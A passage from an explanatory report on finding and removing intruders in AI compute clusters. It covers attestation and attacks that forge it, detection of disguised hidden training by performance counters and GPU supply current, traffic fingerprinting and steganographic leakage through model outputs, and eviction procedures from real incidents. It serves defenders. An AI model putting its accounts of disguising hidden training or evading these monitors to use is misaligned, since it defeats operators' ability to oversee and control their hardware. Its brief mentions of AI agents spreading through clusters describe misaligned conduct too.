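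Some criminals also shorten dwell times by revealing themselves, which spies have no reason to do. Mandiant found that in 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. Missing logs could shorten the reported figures further, since investigators may be able to date an intrusion only from the oldest surviving evidence.

Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 percent a year earlier. The increase is encouraging, but the same limit applies. Both figures cover only intrusions that came to light, so they are weak evidence of the share of all intruders an organisation would catch.

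## Checking machines by attestation and physical measurement

An intruder with full control of a server can falsify almost everything its software reports. Operators can instead use attestation, in which a protected chip signs a report of the software and firmware the server started with. They can also take physical measurements, using a sensor to record something the server can't avoid doing when it works, such as drawing current.

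### How attestation works

Attestation depends on a root of trust, usually a small piece of hardware that ordinary software can't change. The steps are:

1. Before the machine runs its first piece of firmware, the root of trust calculates the firmware's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes.
2. The root of trust adds this hash to a running value, using the hash function H: new value = H(old value, H(component)).
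3. The first component starts, and measures the second in the same way before running it. This continues up to the operating system.
4. A verifier, a separate computer that the operator or tenant trusts, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
5. The root of trust signs the final value and the random number with a secret key stored in the hardware.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the final value with the machine's known-good state.

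The random number stops an intruder who has altered the machine from reusing a report it signed beforehand. The signature shows that the report came from genuine hardware, because the chip's maker certifies the signing key. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for a protected version of Kubernetes, software on the server can't forge such a signature.

Real hashes are very long numbers, but a toy version with two digits shows how the chain works. Suppose that adding a component means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the component's hash and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts at 0, and an intruder has altered the firmware on one of two servers:

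| Component | Hash on the good server | Running value | Hash on the altered server | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Firmware | 27 | 14 | 93 | 80 |
| Operating system loader | 58 | 56 | 58 | 18 |

The verifier receives 18 instead of the expected 56, although the other two components are unchanged. The result also depends on the loading order. If the good server loaded the same firmware and loader in reverse, the result would be 42.

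In the toy version, an intruder could easily add a fourth component that brought the value back to 56. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function. The altered firmware can't change its own measurement either, because the machine recorded it before running the firmware, and later software can only add to the chain.

An AI server needs several attestation reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks one report on a protected virtual machine and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. *PAL\*M* (2026) relies on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to measure the GPU's own start-up code and firmware. Neither kind of report covers the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), so detecting an altered BMC requires a separate root of trust on the server board.

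### What a passing report leaves open

Passing attestation shows that the measured software matched the reference when the machine started, but not that the software was secure. For example, Binarly found flaws in Supermicro's own signed BMC firmware, so a server running that firmware would have matched the reference despite the flaws.

The measurement can also be out of date. A training server may run for weeks without a restart, and the verifier's random number proves only that the signature is new. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password during those weeks, the report stays the same.

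AMD's SEV-SNP creates confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to be safe even from whoever controls the host server. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany found that someone who controls the host could run their own code inside such a machine after it had started, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released processor updates for its main server chips in July and October 2025, before the researchers announced it.

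If an operator records reference values from a server that a supplier or intruder has already altered, the altered firmware will pass every later check. Comparing many supposedly identical servers would reveal a few altered ones, but not a whole delivery with the same alteration. The operator can instead use the manufacturer's reference values, which helps unless someone has compromised the manufacturer.

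Anyone who steals the key that signs attestation reports can produce a valid report for a machine in any condition. Researchers showed in 2025 that stealing such a key costs less than many people had assumed.

### Forged reports and the vendors' replies

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They needed less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the servers, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They also ran GPU work unprotected and still passed the attestation check by presenting another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. On AMD servers, they extracted other secret keys from a protected virtual machine.

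AMD and Intel both said on 28 October 2025 that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it planned no mitigations (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel left its earlier position unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel had also indicated that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

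As a partial remedy, Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. This suits an AI company that owns its servers, because it knows which processors it bought. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless against the company, but an insider could still steal a key from a server in its building.

Other researchers further weakened trust in these reports in 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an attack that requires control of a server's software and brief physical access to install a circuit board costing under $200. The researchers forged reports on Intel servers, but the attack had a more limited effect on AMD servers. Intel and AMD again replied that the attack was outside their threat models.

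For an AI cloud, an attack called Fabricked is more worrying because it requires no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that an intruder who controls an AMD host could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD responded with firmware updates, but these may take months to reach servers. After researchers disclosed two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, AMD listed its own fixes on 12 August but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in November and December (The Hacker News, 2026). Customers then have to get the update from the server maker, as they did with the AMI flaw in BMCs.

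An attacker may not need to forge an attestation report if the verifier doesn't check which machine it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In the attack, a client checks a genuine report from a healthy server while connected to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

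Attestation is therefore good evidence that no remote intruder has altered the firmware on a server with current updates. It is much weaker evidence against tampering by insiders and suppliers with physical access to the hardware, and the vendors don't claim otherwise.

### Performance counters

GPUs count events such as instructions carried out and data read from memory. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, used these performance counters to check whether a program was still behaving as it should. They recorded each program's normal pattern, added markers at the start and end of each step, and compared later runs with the recording. They tested the method on a V100, an older data centre GPU, and an RTX 4060, a consumer card:

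| Attack | GPU | Programs tested | Attacks detected, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a program through a memory error | V100 | 7 general programs | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of an AI model | V100 | 4 image-recognition models | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 general programs | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs | RTX 4060 | 7 general programs | 100% | 4% |

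The method worked less well on very short programs, because the GPU delivered too few readings. On one sorting program, it missed 13 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged a quarter of normal runs. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large cluster, where almost every machine is healthy. Other programs running on the same GPU also made the pattern less clear.

The attacks in the test came from an ordinary user of the GPU who could not tamper with the counters, and they were not designed to imitate the normal pattern. ShadowScope runs in the server's own software, so an intruder with administrator rights could feed it false readings. The researchers have designed a version that would put the checker inside the GPU. It would require a new chip and would slow programs by an average of 4.6 percent.

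*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even an H100 keeps no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The paper proposes giving the GPU a calculation and timing the answer, which should arrive late if hidden work is using the same chip. Each task includes a new random number so that the GPU can't compute the answer in advance. In tests with several kinds of calculation, the delays reflected how busy the GPU was. The tasks consume power and computing time, and the paper presents the results as indications of use rather than proof.

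Rahman and Tajdari also used the GPU's own readings in their classifier for detecting hidden AI training. They tested it on 1,404 runs of training and other work across nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier to detect them. Training spread over several GPUs was especially hard to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it.

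Training is difficult to disguise because it needs roughly three times as much energy per word as ordinary use. When a model trains on a piece of text, it first processes the text as it would in ordinary use. It then works backwards to calculate how to change its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. An operator can spread that energy out or train less, but can't avoid using it.

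Rahman and Tajdari took their power readings from the GPU itself, but checked the readings from one desktop computer against an external smart plug. Other researchers have developed external measurement into a separate detection method.

### Supply current on an H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. Software on the GPU can change the sensor's readings only by changing the work the GPU does. Gargiulo and Kulp took 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. They then tested whether a classifier could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work.

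The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power during weight updates. The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised as ordinary use. One disguise trained only a small add-on to the model and hid the updates among ordinary requests. It escaped the classifier fairly often until the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an intruder who used one would need the GPU for longer.

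*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of GPU and sensor, but its system learned only what permitted work looks like (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It needed no examples of hidden training, which is an advantage against unforeseen disguises. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

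| Study | Hardware | Workloads | Result on declared or undisguised work | Detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest new disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 17 AI models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three new disguises. 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with the added rule |
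| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours, with one small AI model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% for five disguises |

The studies used different workloads and disguises, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. Kimpson did not test an opponent who adjusts a disguise in response to the detector.

In Kimpson's study, when the reference recordings left out idle time, the system raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the GPU was idle, which staff would notice quickly. But if the recordings included even a small amount of training, the system could miss hidden training later and give no sign of failure. Deliberately running known training is one way to check the system, but it does not catch every such failure. In one case, the system still flagged ordinary training but missed a better-hidden kind.

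The recordings should also come from several days. A reference made from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

Scale is a larger obstacle. Each experiment measured one GPU, whereas NVIDIA's full-size cluster has 4,608. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, that cluster would produce about 520 an hour. A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, but even a much lower one would keep staff busy. Rental clouds pose another problem because their tenants run far more than three kinds of work. The method best suits machines with a narrow, declared purpose, such as servers that only answer users' requests.

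*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a few physical quantities to derive an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, given a recording of power draw. It does not try to identify what kind of work ran. Kimpson adds that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure how much power it should have used.

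All this work on current and power was meant for outside inspectors who don't trust the company that owns the chips. An operator looking for an intruder has an easier task, since it can install its own sensors where it likes. It still has to keep the recordings on a system the intruder can't reach.

### Fingerprinting all traffic

Hidden computing is of little use to an intruder who can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes through it and sends the hashes to an auditor, while the data centre's owner keeps the original data. The auditor can later ask for any part of the data and check that it matches the hash, so nobody can alter the record undetected.

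The device also removes places where someone could hide a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in the traffic, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule because their timing can also carry information. Optical splitters let the owner and the auditor each watch what the other's equipment does, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

Nobody has yet built the device. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and a typical data centre link carries about 2,500 times as much. They argue that existing network equipment already does the individual tasks at the necessary speed, which is plausible, but a working prototype would be much better evidence.

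Some hidden channels would remain even in a perfect version. An AI model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and someone who controlled them could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or piece of a word. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is answering users and the intruder controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues think making the models' answers exactly reproducible could almost close this channel. They consider it futile to try to block every bit, and their design does not limit hidden messages coming in.

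The auditor can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large-scale cheating. With one false record in a million, 3,200 checks give only about a 0.3 percent chance of finding one, and a 95 percent chance would take about three million checks.

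### Hidden computation and dormant access

Apart from ShadowScope's tests, these experiments test ways to detect unauthorized work on computers. A dormant foothold does almost no work, so it gives these methods little to detect. Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords needed no computing between visits, and an intruder waiting for a chance to shut down a site has no reason to train a model on its GPUs.

Suppose a hidden program runs once a day for one second and draws an extra 10 watts, using 10 joules. A server that draws 10 kilowatts uses 864 million joules in a day, so the program accounts for about one part in 86 million. No power meter could distinguish that from normal variation. The program would probably also run on the server's main processor or its BMC, where a sensor on the GPU's power cable would not register it. Kimpson's test counts an idle GPU as permitted work, so a GPU in a compromised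 but idle server would pass.

Better sensors would not solve this, because the intruder can simply do less. The methods therefore cover different threats:

| Method | Hidden training or mining | Dormant foothold |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Misses work that runs as an ordinary job | Can reveal altered firmware or start-up software without waiting for the intruder to act |
| Performance counters | Can reveal it if the readings are genuine | Almost no signal |
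| Supply current | Can reveal it, so far only on single GPUs | Almost no signal |
| Fingerprinting of traffic | Can help reveal results leaving the site | Preserves evidence when the foothold communicates, but someone has to look for it |

Of these methods, only attestation could find a foothold that stays completely inactive, because altered firmware has a different hash even if it never does anything. The foothold has to be in a component that the machine measures, the reference hash has to be correct, and the machine has to restart after the intruder makes the change. Servers in large training clusters fail often, so an operator could check each one as it rejoins the cluster without stopping the training run. The check would miss a foothold held only in memory, but the restart would remove it.

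Traffic records offer the next best chance of finding a dormant foothold. A foothold is useful only if the intruder can eventually reach it, and many occasionally contact an outside server for instructions. Random checks would rarely catch such a brief contact. But if investigators later learn which address the intruder used, they can search months of stored traffic for it and use the hashes to verify that nobody has edited the record.

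Neither attestation nor physical measurement would identify a stolen password, an added account or a copied key as a foothold. In these cases the server's firmware is unchanged and the intruder's connection looks like a normal login. Finding these footholds still requires checking who has access and whether each person should have it.

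## Removing an intruder and showing that access has ended

An operator who finds one foothold has to assume that the intruder has others.

### Velvet Ant's three ways back

In June 2026, the security firm Sygnia described how Velvet Ant, an espionage group linked to China, had stayed in one organisation's network for nearly a decade. Sygnia didn't name the victim, but *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a provider of critical infrastructure. The oldest traces of the intrusion date from 2016. The most sensitive servers had no direct internet connection, so the group reached them through other servers that did.

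Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* lists three ways the group kept its access. It altered the Linux module that checks passwords to accept a secret password as well, and some versions of the module recorded real users' passwords. It replaced OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely, with versions that recorded passwords and typed commands. It also added its own login keys to the servers' lists of accepted keys.

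Removing one or two of these would have left the group with a way in. If the staff had changed every account's password, the secret password and the added keys would still have worked, and the altered software would have recorded the new passwords. If they had replaced all the altered software but missed the keys, the group could have logged in with a key and altered the software again. If they had deleted the keys and replaced only OpenSSH, the module would still have accepted the secret password.

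Replacing the software was risky because the administrators also used it to log in. One incompatible file could have locked them out of a server they needed to repair. Most of the affected servers couldn't download clean software, and they ran several versions of Linux, each needing its own replacement files. As Mitchell (2026) reports in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, Sygnia rehearsed the work in a laboratory, recorded each server's setup beforehand, prepared ways to undo a failed change, and checked immediately after each replacement that logins worked.

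This would be easier on an AI cluster because its machines are nearly identical, so one tested package could work on hundreds of them. But a bad package could lock the staff out of hundreds of machines at once, so they should try each package on a single server first. They also need another way into the machines, which the BMC can provide if they have good reason to trust it.

Sygnia's report does not say how Velvet Ant first got into the internet-facing servers. If the victim doesn't know either, the group may be able to get in the same way again, even after a perfect clean-up.

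### A miner that could grow back

Ordinary criminals also prepare for attempts to remove them. The security company Group-IB (2026) investigated a cryptocurrency miner it had found on Linux servers in May. The intruders came in through a trusted outside company and gained control of the root account. They then used root to act as several ordinary users without needing their passwords, and planted scheduled tasks in those users' accounts.

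Root activity tends to set off alarms, so a responder would probably start with the root account. But cleaning only that account would have left the scheduled tasks in place, and they would have reinstalled the miner. The intruders had also stopped the logging services and tampered with the login records, making it harder to work out which other accounts they had used.

The miner deleted its own file after starting and ran only in memory, so a disk scan would not have found it. A restart would have destroyed the best evidence of the miner without removing the tasks that could bring it back.

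### The order of eviction

CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* distinguishes eviction from eradication, which removes only malicious software and other technical traces. In the Group-IB case, deleting the miner would have been eradication, while eviction would also have required finding the other accounts and closing the route through the outside company.

CISA's most detailed public instructions come from an earlier case. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, and used it to enter several US government agencies. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise* told those agencies to complete every step in the order given. Adapted to an AI cluster, the sequence would be roughly this:

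1. Find the extent. Staff list the machines the intruder touched and every password or key stored on them. If they can't show that a key is safe, they assume the intruder has it. They discuss the plan only on systems outside the compromised network, where the intruder can't read it.
2. Preserve evidence. Staff copy memory, disks and logs before restarting or wiping anything.
3. Isolate. Staff cut the intruder's connections to the outside world and between machines.
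4. Revoke credentials together. If staff cancel passwords one day and keys the next, the intruder can use a key to create a new account in between.
5. Rebuild from a known-good state, starting with the control plane and the scheduler, since these can send malicious work to every machine below them.
6. Restore or replace firmware.
7. Verify that staff have finished each task on each machine and account. Any machine they haven't finished stays off the network.
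8. Keep watching after reconnection.

CISA schedules most password changes after the rebuild. The Velvet Ant case supports this order, because a new password typed into a compromised server goes straight to the intruder. An operator can still cancel the old credentials at once and issue new ones only on rebuilt machines.

Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of user accounts, uses a master key to protect the electronic tickets that prove who has logged in. CISA says to reset this key twice, because the directory also accepts the previous key. A single reset would leave an intruder's forged tickets valid.

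CISA (2021) told agencies following the SolarWinds procedure to expect three to five days without the internet. An agency that could confidently identify every compromised machine and account could take only those offline. An AI cloud provider would have a strong incentive to claim such confidence, since every idle hour costs money, but stolen credentials make the claim hard to support.

CISA released the *Eviction Strategies Tool* in July 2025. It matches an intruder's known methods to more than 100 countermeasures and lists the preparation and risks for each. It can only match methods that investigators have found, so the investigation still has to come first. In MeriTalk, CISA's Jermaine Roebuck says that organisations have struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in the right order.

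### Whether to watch first

Responders disagree about whether to watch an intruder for a while before acting or to cut off their access at once.

The argument for watching an intruder before removing it is that the intruder doesn't yet know it has been discovered. Each visit may reveal another account or machine it uses, while a partial clean-up would alert it and prompt it to use a foothold that nobody has found. OpenAI's first attempt to remove its agents was partial and failed within two days.

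The argument for acting at once is that watching gives the intruder time to copy another model, create more accounts or, if they reach the power controls, cause damage. Watching helps only if someone understands the activity and can stop it quickly. OpenAI's staff did not understand it at first.

CISA has set different deadlines for responding to intrusions. After SolarWinds, it gave agencies up to 90 days from discovering further intruder activity to complete the required phases. In September 2025, when intruders were breaking into Cisco firewalls, CISA (2025) required copies of the devices' memory by the end of the next day. This difference is reasonable because rebuilding a whole network's accounts takes far more planning than examining a known type of device.

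How long defenders can watch an intruder before removing it also depends on how long it has already been there. If a spy could have been stealing for ten years, another week adds little to the possible loss. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, spread so fast that a week would have been far too long. But even a patient spy may act quickly after noticing the defenders.

A sensible compromise is to quietly block the most damaging actions first, such as bulk copying of model weights and commands to the cooling system, and then spend a short, fixed time finding the rest of the intruder's access. Staff should agree in advance on what would make them cut off that access immediately. If they can't watch the intruder reliably, they should cut it off right away.

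### Rebuilding 512 machines

Suppose that an operator has to rebuild a cluster of 512 machines and can handle 64 at a time. Each batch takes six hours, including checks:

Number of batches: 512 / 64 = 8

Total time: 8 × 6 = 48 hours

Capacity still running: (512 − 64) / 512 = 87.5%

Cleaning the machines in turn looks much better than a complete shutdown, but the machines still waiting are compromised and can reinfect the clean ones if they share a network, a scheduler or passwords.

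Suppose, purely for illustration, that each clean machine has a 10 percent chance of reinfection during every later six-hour batch. Staff rebuild each machine once and don't notice the reinfections. On average, the results would be:

| Hours since the start | Machines rebuilt | Of these, compromised again | Machines still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0 | 448 |
| 24 | 256 | 36 | 256 |
| 36 | 384 | 84 | 128 |
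| 48 | 512 | 147 | 0 |

The staff would have rebuilt every machine, yet 29 percent of the cluster would be compromised. Even one reinfected machine could start the problem again.

Isolating rebuilt machines from those still waiting to be rebuilt prevents this. The rebuilt machines need their own network, scheduler and administrator accounts, and they must not run programs from storage that the waiting machines can change. Staff move a machine across only after rebuilding and checking it. The two groups' BMCs also need to be separated, because an intruder could otherwise cross between the groups through the management network.

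Isolation also makes the 87.5 percent less useful. Small, unrelated jobs can be split between the two groups, but a single training run can't safely span both. Halfway through the rebuild, the larger group has only 256 machines, so no training run can safely use more than half the cluster.

The operator also has to decide whether the waiting machines should do any work, since the intruder may be able to read or corrupt it. If they stay switched off, only the rebuilt machines contribute. Their number rises from zero during the first batch to 448 during the last, so an average of 224 machines run over the 48 hours, or about 44 percent of capacity. A company training a valuable model might prefer that loss to a model it can't trust. It would also need to restart from a saved copy made before the intrusion, or find a way to check the later copies.

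### Restoring or discarding suspect hardware

A rebuild replaces the software on the disk, but staff still have to decide what to do with hardware whose firmware an intruder may have altered.

The Cisco firewall case supports both sides. The intruders exploited zero-days and, according to HSToday's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise*, altered the devices' read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. In an emergency directive, CISA (2025) ordered federal agencies to disconnect models that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade the ones they kept.

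An organisation that installed every Cisco update could still have had an intruder six months later. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and its British counterpart described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor in Cisco firewalls that survived both the patches and ordinary restarts. Cisco (2026) confirmed that a previously unknown way of keeping access had survived the upgrade it released in September 2025. According to Hackread's *Cisco Firewalls Hit by Stealthy FIRESTARTER Backdoor*, intruders had used the backdoor to return to some devices as recently as March 2026.

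Staff may not know every place where an intruder can hide, which supports discarding suspect equipment. The iLOBleed malware, which faked firmware updates on HPE servers, is another reason for caution.

But FIRESTARTER also shows that hardware can be recoverable once responders understand how the intruder keeps access. The malware reinstalled itself when it detected a shutdown, so it couldn't survive a sudden loss of power. National Law Review reports that CISA advised unplugging the device from every power source for at least a minute, and that CISA and Cisco also recommended wiping it and installing clean software. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, required cloud providers to unplug these devices. It gave providers that had found no sign of compromise until 24 April to install the new patches.

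Discarding all the hardware in an AI cluster would be very expensive, and replacement accelerators may take months to arrive. The new parts could also have their own weaknesses. Agencies responding to the SolarWinds compromise had a cheaper option for their network devices. They could compare the firmware with the manufacturer's hashes, load a clean copy and restart.

Whether to restore or replace a part should depend on whether staff can rewrite its firmware without relying on the software they suspect. Restoring it is reasonable if they can write directly to the memory chip and then check the result by attestation from a separate root of trust. Otherwise, they should replace it. That rarely means replacing the whole server, because staff can often swap a motherboard with a suspect BMC and keep the accelerators, provided they check the accelerators' firmware separately.

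Operators should store hardware under investigation, because it may be the only evidence of how the intruder kept access. If they resell it, the intruder could still have access to it under the next owner.

### When the intruder has reached power or cooling

Staff can usually disconnect a compromised server immediately. But disconnecting a cooling controller while the processors are running could cause the overheating that staff are trying to prevent. When a cooling controller is compromised, they therefore have to protect the equipment before they preserve evidence or plan a rebuild.

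Engineers should first check temperatures and flow with instruments that don't depend on the suspect controller, because an intruder may have falsified its readings. They can then switch the pumps and valves to manual control and reduce the computing load, which gives them more time if cooling fails. They should lower a very large load gradually, since a sudden drop can disturb the grid. Hard-wired safety interlocks should stay on throughout.

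The dispute over watching the intruder is easier to settle when the intruder can reach the cooling controllers. An intruder who realises that an eviction has begun may stop the cooling, so the operator should close the route to the controllers before taking any step the intruder would notice. Staff can then continue to investigate the office network or the servers.

To rebuild, staff have to reload each controller's program and settings from a copy the intruder couldn't change, then test it with the real pumps and alarms. They should work on one cooling unit at a time while a spare carries the load. Reloading is not enough if the intruder is still in the network, as was the case at the Polish heat plant.

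CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide* says the tool covers methods used against ordinary company networks and may cover those used against industrial systems in a later version. The tool has a template for Volt Typhoon, but if the group had reached an operator's cooling controls, the operator would need its own plan for them.

### Why silence proves little

After an eviction, the absence of alarms is good evidence that access has ended only if an intruder who remained would have triggered one. A cryptocurrency miner would probably trigger an alarm, but a patient spy might not. Velvet Ant's altered login software produced no unusual log entries, so the victim could have waited years without an alarm.

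Some simple probability shows the difference. Let *r* be the chance that a foothold remains after the clean-up, and *s* the chance that such a foothold would cause no alarm in a given month. After *n* months without an alarm, the chance that a foothold remains is:

*r* × *s*ⁿ / (*r* × *s*ⁿ + 1 − *r*)

Suppose that *r* is 20 percent:

| Remaining intruder | Chance of a silent month (*s*) | Months of silence | Chance that a foothold remains |
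|---|---|---|---|
| Busy miner | 10% | 1 | 2% |
| Patient spy | 90% | 3 | 15% |
| Patient spy | 90% | 12 | 7% |
| Spy whom the alarms can't detect | 100% | Any number | 20% |

The numbers are invented, and real months are not independent, because an intruder who escapes one month's checks will probably escape the same checks the next month. A long silence is therefore even weaker evidence than it appears from the table.

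Better evidence comes from tests that would fail if the intruder still had a foothold. Staff can try the old passwords, keys and login sessions to confirm that none still work. They can compare each server's login software, accounts, accepted keys and scheduled tasks with a trusted list. Attestation can check the firmware it covers. Someone who didn't carry out the clean-up should repeat a sample of these checks, preferably from a separate system.

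Each test covers only one kind of foothold, so the operator should record which footholds each test ruled out and what remains untested. For example, attestation could show that a BMC's firmware is genuine without revealing an account the intruder added to the BMC, so staff would have to check its accounts as well.

No set of tests can prove that every foothold is gone. CISA asked agencies affected by the SolarWinds compromise to give their leaders an estimate of the remaining risk before reconnecting to the internet, and then to keep watching closely because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". An AI cloud operator should do the same and set a condition for reopening the investigation, such as any attempt to use a cancelled key. It should also keep records from before the eviction so that staff can search them again if a later discovery elsewhere gives them something new to look for.

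### Whom the operator has to tell

In the United States, an AI cloud provider's reporting duties depend on who owns it and whom it serves. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors cleared for secret work must report a cyber incident to the Department of War within 72 hours. Publicly traded companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. A private AI company with no defence contracts may have neither duty.

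A broader rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that it was still there on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

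CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, communications and energy. A large AI cloud would probably be among them, but the final definition isn't public, and companies and members of Congress have objected that the proposed definition is too broad. IAPS wants the government to ensure the rule covers relevant AI data centres, or to set up voluntary information sharing and write reporting duties into federal contracts.

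Even if the rule covers AI clouds, it may miss some hidden intruders. An organisation has 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, so it has no duty to report an intruder it hasn't detected. The incident must also be substantial, for example because it seriously disrupts operations or compromises confidential information. It is less clear whether an organisation would have to report an intruder who had stolen one password and was waiting. Pre-positioning can look like this when it is first discovered, and an early warning would greatly help other operators.

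Reporting can also conflict with eviction. An SEC filing is public, so it could alert an intruder whom staff are still watching. A CIRCIA report goes to CISA and carries less of that risk. Operators will often have to report before they know the full extent of the intrusion, and the proposed CIRCIA rule allows for this by requiring further reports as they learn more.

Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) adds that the proposal would require organisations to preserve records of an incident. An operator rushing to return machines to service could wipe those records during the rebuild, so before rebuilding the first batch, staff should decide what to copy and where to keep it.
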